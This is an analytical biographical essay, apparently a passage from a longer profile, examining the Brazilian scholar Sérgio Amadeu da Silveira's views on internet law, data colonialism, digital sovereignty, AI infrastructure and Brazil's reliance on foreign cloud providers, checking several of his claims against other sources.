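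Silveira called the Marco Civil the best internet law any country had passed, but he admitted that it had loopholes. He overstated its protections when he said no authority could obtain a user's data without a court order, as he had just explained that the police could get subscriber details from access providers without one. The law also makes those providers keep connection records, for one year instead of the three Azeredo had proposed. Azeredo's bill became law in 2012, after Congress had cut most of it. Silveira also valued the role the Marco Civil gave courts in removing posts, a protection the Supreme Court weakened in June 2025.

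The articles and the 2007 interview show that he took part in the public debate from early on, but not how much he shaped the bill. He said that "we" had managed to pass the law and credited organised civil society, without describing his own part.

### CGI.br and the price of a connection

Silveira first served on CGI.br from 2003 to 2005, while he was at the ITI. He returned in 2017 and stayed until the end of May 2020. His interviews from those years show his public arguments, but not what he said or how he voted in the committee.

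In February 2017 Silveira told Santos (2017) that the telecoms companies, which the law now prevented from charging by type of use, wanted to charge more by limiting data in home broadband plans. An official at Anatel, the telecoms regulator, had told him that poor people did not stream and were paying for the broadband of the rich. Silveira answered that in 2015, among internet users with an income of up to one minimum wage, 48% used music services such as Spotify and 51% watched videos online.

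These figures refute the official's claim that the poor do not stream. But they don't show how much data poorer users consumed, and a cheaper plan with a limit might have suited some of them. Silveira did not believe prices would fall. He said he had asked the official whether the companies wanted to help the poor or earn more, and had received a confused reply.

He also opposed a change in the law that would let the companies keep assets, which he valued at R$100 billion, from their public concessions. He wanted the state to pay for a national broadband plan with publicly owned main lines, many competing local providers and connection cooperatives. He had made a similar argument for public spending on the telecentros.

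By April 2020, near the end of his second term, he was worried about proposals to fight disinformation by weakening the Marco Civil. He thought their supporters were naive and that removing civil rights would not stop the far right's disinformation networks.

### LabLivre

At UFABC, Silveira coordinates the Laboratório de Tecnologias Livres (Free Technologies Laboratory), or LabLivre. LabLivre's *Guia rápido sobre soberania digital e soberania de dados* (2024) lists 19 other researchers from various fields and institutions, including João Cassino, Silveira's former colleague at São Paulo's city hall. The guide does not give the laboratory's founding date or name a founder.

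One of its projects, with the Ministry of Culture, was a survey of free software for cultural work. LabLivre asked users and developers in fields from architecture and music to museums and the circus which programs worked best. The researchers planned to interview some participants and then propose ways to support such software. The call for participants is undated, and the survey's outcome is unclear.

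The 2024 guide for municipal officials recommends free software, public hearings on new digital services and a risk assessment before a city adopts any automated system. It also says that municipalities should have their own data centres, sharing the cost with their neighbours if necessary. Many Brazilian municipalities have fewer than 10,000 inhabitants and could hardly run a data centre alone.

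The guide's most specific proposal is for "digital agents", modelled on Brazil's community health workers. They would help residents use public websites and, before the city adopted a new service, try it out with them. The suggested ratio is two agents for every 2,000 people, one at a fixed place such as a school or health post and the other visiting homes, so a city of 100,000 would need 100. LabLivre suggests training students for the job and expects their spending to bring in some tax revenue. It gives no budget, although running costs had been the main expense of the telecentros.

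## Books on data, algorithms and digital sovereignty, 2017–2026

By 2017 Silveira's main subject had shifted from who owns software to who holds the data people leave behind when they use it. *Tudo sobre tod@s* (Everything about everyone, 2017) is about the market in personal data, and *Democracia e os códigos invisíveis* (Democracy and the invisible codes, 2019) is about algorithms and politics.

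### The market in personal data

Silveira traces this market to the crash in internet shares in 2000. Google and other companies then turned to collecting data, he told Padilha and Facioli. Google gave its services away and gathered information about their users. These companies look for patterns in the data, sort users into narrow groups and sell advertisers access to the groups most likely to buy. More detailed profiles are worth more to advertisers, so the companies have a reason to keep collecting data.

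Silveira had distrusted Microsoft's free copies for schools in 2004, and he later distrusted free online classrooms for a similar reason. When a businessman accused him during the pandemic of doubting the honesty of Google and Microsoft, he answered that he did not doubt it at all, but that their business model was to collect personal data and sell the analysis. This describes Google well but Microsoft less well, since most of Microsoft's income comes from licences and subscriptions.

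He also rejects the common comparison of data with oil, because somebody has to design data before anyone can collect them, whereas oil exists before anyone drills for it. His example is the Brazilian identity number, which officials invented to link certain facts about a person and which reveals nothing about who that person is. Similarly, Facebook chose to count "likes", and others then treated them as a measure of personality. Silveira concludes that social scientists should ask who designed a dataset and why before treating it as a picture of reality.

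The example he finds most alarming is a study by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, who trained an algorithm to tell from photographs whether people were gay. He cites its accuracy as 81% for men and 71% for women, and compares the work to Cesare Lombroso's 19th-century attempts to recognise criminals by their features. Those figures come from a test in which the algorithm was given photographs of one gay and one straight person and had to pick out the gay person, so guessing would have scored 50%.

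### Modulation and democracy

Modulation is Silveira's term for how platforms steer behaviour by controlling what people see, read and hear. Unlike a politician, who tries to persuade with words, a platform can influence people by choosing which posts reach them. He had the core of this idea by 2016. In *Fortalezas do pensamento não podem ser destruídas por bombas* (Silveira and Tramontano, 2016), he said that the age of blogs had been more democratic than Facebook, where people who wanted a large audience depended on the company's algorithms or had to pay. In his view, Facebook had therefore given the rich back much of the power they had in the days of mass media.

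He later set out three hypotheses about how algorithms can harm democracy: by giving some political forces an unfair advantage in reaching voters, by shaping public opinion without anyone being able to see how, and by relying on surveillance that destroys privacy.

There is good evidence of unequal reach on at least one platform. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared users who saw posts ranked by algorithm with users who saw them in chronological order. In six of the seven countries studied, which did not include Brazil, the ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

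It is harder to show that what people see changes what they think. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen American Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. The users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

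Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off. Users who switched it on for seven weeks moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched it off did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. This may be why switching off the ranking on Facebook had so little effect. But the X experiment did not change users' party identification, so it supports only a modest version of modulation.

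In 2020 Silveira said that anyone who claimed Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had won the 2016 election for Donald Trump still had to prove it. He also said that nobody could show that platforms favoured extremists, because the companies did not allow independent audits. He was sure that disinformation affected public debate, but said that he and his colleagues were still studying how much.

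The argument about surveillance doesn't depend on whether anyone changes their vote. Silveira told the Institute of Network Cultures, in *Digital Tribulations 9* (2026), that the state of Paraná makes teachers photograph children so that facial recognition software can take attendance. He also said that if a street camera wrongly identified him in his middle-class district, probably nothing would happen because he is an older white man, but that the same mistake could be fatal on the edge of the city. These are strong reasons to worry about facial recognition, but weak evidence about social media companies, because the systems belong to state governments.

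He wants the platforms regulated. In an undated opinion piece listed by Latinoamérica21, he argues that technology billionaires spread the false idea that controlling social networks is censorship. He had also opposed weakening the Marco Civil, which left the removal of posts largely to the courts. These positions conflict if regulation means making companies delete more posts on their own judgement, but not if it means opening algorithms to audit.

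### Data colonialism

Silveira, João Cassino and Joyce Souza edited *Colonialismo de dados* (Cassino, Souza and Silveira, 2021). Its ten chapters cover subjects including public health, universities and a digital currency created by two indigenous communities. The contributors were Silveira and postgraduate researchers at UFABC, all members of his laboratory, LabLivre. The book therefore develops his ideas more than it tests them. He calls data colonialism a hypothesis in the title of his own chapter.

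The term "data colonialism" comes from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who define it as an emerging order that turns human life into data for continuous extraction and profit. They apply it to people in rich and poor countries alike. Silveira puts more weight on the difference between the two groups of countries, and borrows the idea of "coloniality" from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. Coloniality survives the end of colonial rule in habits of thought, including the belief that knowledge from rich countries is superior.

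Silveira opens his chapter with a contract that São Paulo's state court announced in February 2019. Microsoft would build the court a digital platform and store its cases for R$1.32 billion, without a tender. The court expected its fixed annual costs to fall by 40% after five years. The National Council of Justice blocked the deal, mainly because Brazilian courts were supposed to be moving towards a single system.

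Silveira is struck that nobody in the press or Congress asked whether an American company should hold these records, or what Brazilian researchers could have built with the money. He calls such matters "non-questions". He exaggerates a little, since the council member who first suspended the contract warned that a foreign company's access to court data could threaten national interests.

His other main example is SiSU, the system through which students apply to public universities. In 2020 the education ministry moved it to Microsoft's cloud, expecting to save about R$22 million over five years. The system handled 3.5 million applications from 1.8 million students, at up to 7,000 a minute by his account. The data included students' marks, family income and disabilities. Silveira thinks this data probably went to servers in the United States, but he does not establish this.

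He blames free-market thinking for making such decisions look like common sense. If a government must always buy the best product at the lowest price, it will buy from companies that already know how to make it. Brazilian institutions then never get the practice they need to compete, and they look even less ready when the government next buys.

This is a good argument, but it works without the word "colonialism". Economists have long used a similar one to justify protecting new industries until they can compete. It has the same weakness, too, in that the state may pay more for years and still not get a good product.

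The colonial comparison has limits. European powers took land by force and enslaved people, whereas the education ministry chose Microsoft and expected to save money. Silveira can reply that coloniality is about how officials think, but two contracts are weak evidence of colonial thinking, because officials with no bias towards foreign technology might also have picked the cheaper service.

His own doctoral thesis suggests another objection, since copying information takes nothing from whoever already has it. The ministry still has its data after Microsoft stores them. Brazil may lose control over who else uses the data, and the skills and income that come from running the system. These losses matter, but they are closer to the technological dependence he described in 2004 than to colonial plunder.

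Silveira has kept using the idea. He wrote the opening text of *Colonialismo digital* (Faustino and Lippold, 2023), on imperialism and neoliberal doctrine.

### Digital sovereignty

Silveira's answer to data colonialism is digital sovereignty. In *Soberania e tecnodiversidade* (Silveira, 2025), he defines it as the capacity to define, develop and choose how to use digital technologies in the interests of the state and, more broadly, of society and its communities. He compares it to food sovereignty, a term the peasant movement Via Campesina coined in 1996 for a community's right to decide what it plants and eats.

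Silveira and Xiong (2025) try to measure digital sovereignty in *Índice de soberania digital*. Jeff Xiong, who works at East China Normal University in Shanghai, devised the index, which covers data, infrastructure, governance and technical capacity. Each indicator is scored from 1, for a country that has not treated independence as a concern, to 5, for one that depends little or not at all on others. Brazil gets 3 for its data protection law and 2 for basic hardware, since it has chip designers but no chip fabrication plants. It gets 1 each for storing data at home, controlling transfers abroad and distributing the value of its data.

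The scores are the authors' judgements. They admit that Brazil's rules on transfers abroad could have earned a 2 or 3, but they give Brazil a 1 because they think the rules are too permissive. That score doesn't fit their own definition, since Brazil plainly has treated transfers as a concern. The index is more useful as a list of dependencies than as a way to rank countries.

The article recommends cooperation with countries such as China. This could give Brazil more bargaining power with American suppliers, but it could also make Brazil dependent on its new partners instead.

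Silveira's other proposals start with universities. In 2020 lecturers at UFABC suggested surveying what students and staff needed, then building a teaching platform with open code. Silveira thought the university had the skills to build it and that servers and bandwidth were the likely obstacles. He now wants publicly controlled data centres that share the load between institutions, support for community internet providers, and government purchasing that favours free software and local development. But in the 2026 interview he said there was no immediate alternative to the big American companies and no point in promising to remove them all from public administration.

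His best example of what the state can do is Pix, the Central Bank's instant payment system, which Brazilians use so widely that he considers its abolition unthinkable. His hypothesis is that the banks accepted Pix because WhatsApp was about to launch its own payments. Pix shows that a Brazilian public body can design and run a digital service for a whole country. But Pix has a narrow purpose, while a general cloud has to keep up with the many products that Amazon and Microsoft offer.

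ABES, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, instead proposes "competitive digital sovereignty", in which Brazil would develop its own technology within global innovation networks. Silveira says this would leave Brazilian firms making applications for the big companies while the population supplied the data. The association's members have an obvious interest, and he notes that it also opposed the government's free software policies. But the economic case for renting is serious, and Silveira and Rodolfo Avelino accept part of it in a chapter of *Estudos sociopolíticos da Inteligência Artificial* (Iasulaitis and Silveira, 2025), where they agree that renting a cloud costs less than running a data centre.

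National control would also do little to protect Brazilians from their own government. Silveira says he does not want to be watched by enemies who might be in power, and he considers the far right a continuing threat. Control of a public data centre would pass to whoever won the next election. He prefers to spread data across several public bodies, which would reduce this danger only if those bodies could refuse the government's requests.

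### Artificial intelligence

Silveira prefers the phrase "actually existing artificial intelligence" because he thinks the usual term mystifies the technology. He describes today's AI as an enormous machine made up of data centres, fast processors, algorithms and huge datasets. In training, the algorithms extract statistical patterns from the data to create a model that can produce text or recognise images. Few countries can afford to build the largest models, so he expects AI to make poorer countries more dependent.

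In their chapter, Silveira and Avelino calculate the cost of training a model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta used 2,048 specialised processors for 21 days. At a rental price of US$3.93 per processor per hour, that comes to just over US$4 million.

The calculation is correct, though it leaves out salaries and failed attempts, and the most advanced models cost far more. Few Brazilian laboratories could pay that amount, but the federal government could, and São Paulo's court had been ready to spend many times as much on its platform. Brazil also does not have to train every model it uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Silveira discusses, publishes models that anyone can download and run on their own servers.

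The chapter is more convincing on market concentration. In 2022 Amazon had 40% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure and Microsoft had 21.5%. The top five companies, which also included Alibaba, Google and Huawei, together had about 81%.

Silveira is less reliable on what AI can do. In the 2025 article he wrote that AI did not yet have general capability, which he defined as a single AI doing several different activities. ChatGPT could already translate, write programs and interpret images, so he was wrong by his own definition. His chapter with Avelino even quotes a GPT-3-generated description of language models that translate, summarise and answer questions.

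Some of his figures are also wrong. His 2024 slides give Google's language model LaMDA 1.56 trillion parameters and a carbon dioxide footprint of 36,000 tonnes. According to Thoppilan and colleagues' *LaMDA* (2022), the largest version of the model had 137 billion parameters, and 1.56 trillion was the number of words in its training data. They estimated the footprint at about 26 tonnes, so the slides overstate it more than a thousandfold.

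The 2025 article has a smaller problem of this kind. Silveira writes that one question to ChatGPT uses as much electricity as a 10-watt lamp does in 2.52 minutes, and that 700 million questions a day use as much as 35,000 American homes. Multiplying his first figure by 700 million gives a total closer to 10,000 homes. The study he quotes may have assumed longer questions or growing use. These mistakes weaken his case on the environment but do not affect his argument about who controls the infrastructure.

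He proposes smaller systems that use less data and suit local needs. He mentions federated learning as one method, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their raw data. He also draws on the philosopher Yuk Hui, who argues that different cultures can develop different kinds of technology, an idea Silveira calls technodiversity. He gives little detail on how well such systems would perform, which a hospital or ministry would need to know before choosing one.

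### The 2026 election programme and the government's clouds

By 2026 digital sovereignty had become part of official politics. The science ministry published a discussion paper, *Soberania Digital no Brasil* (MCTI, 2026). CGI.br had a group on the subject led by Avelino, according to Insper's *Câmara temática do CGI.br amplia debate sobre soberania digital* (2026).

On 26 August the Rede pela Soberania Digital, a campaign network, launched a ten-point programme for that year's elections. Queiroz (2026), in *Decálogo leva à eleição proposta para reduzir dependência tecnológica do Brasil*, reports that it calls for making free software the rule in government purchasing and gradually moving critical services to public or national infrastructure. It would also ban cloud contracts that prevent audits or make it hard to move data elsewhere, and suspend police use of facial recognition. Much of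 this matches what Silveira has proposed, although the similarity does not mean he helped write the programme.

Each of the ten points has an indicator so voters can check whether politicians kept their promises. The network also says it will demand budgets and deadlines from those who sign. But Queiroz points out that the programme does not estimate what public clouds, data centres or university computing would cost. LabLivre's 2024 guide for municipalities also lacked cost estimates.

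Queiroz judged Lula the closest of the main presidential candidates to the programme, though Lula had not accepted all of it. José Dirceu, who had brought Silveira into the federal government in 2003, was running for Congress and promised a network of public data centres for the state and universities.

The government continued to rely on foreign technology. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* reported in November 2026 that federal bodies used services from Amazon, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei, often through Brazil's state-owned data companies. Silveira had called one of them, Serpro, a reseller for the Americans. Serpro and Dataprev run a "government cloud" in Brazilian data centres, but the Amazon equipment they use depends on external components for some management and operating functions.

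Silveira argues that such clouds are not sovereign because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from companies under their jurisdiction, even if the data are stored abroad. He cites a French Senate hearing in June 2025, at which a Microsoft representative would not guarantee that French data were out of American reach. The representative also said that no such transfer had ever happened.

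Silveira is right that keeping servers in Brazil does not remove the risk, but he overstates the reach of the CLOUD Act when he says it could be used to block machines anywhere in the world. The act lets American authorities demand data, but only through legal procedures. The United States would more likely use sanctions to cut off a service. In July 2025 it sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, which left Brazilian banks with possible conflicts between American and Brazilian law until it lifted the sanctions that December.

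Brazil's federal audit court shares some of these concerns. In a 2026 ruling it found weaknesses in the government cloud, including technological dependence and the risk that foreign authorities could issue orders affecting its data. It told Serpro and Dataprev to plan for at least two data centres per supplier, in different places. Serpro says that Brazilian law governs its systems and that its partners have no direct access to protected data. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because confidentiality clauses keep parts of the contracts secret.
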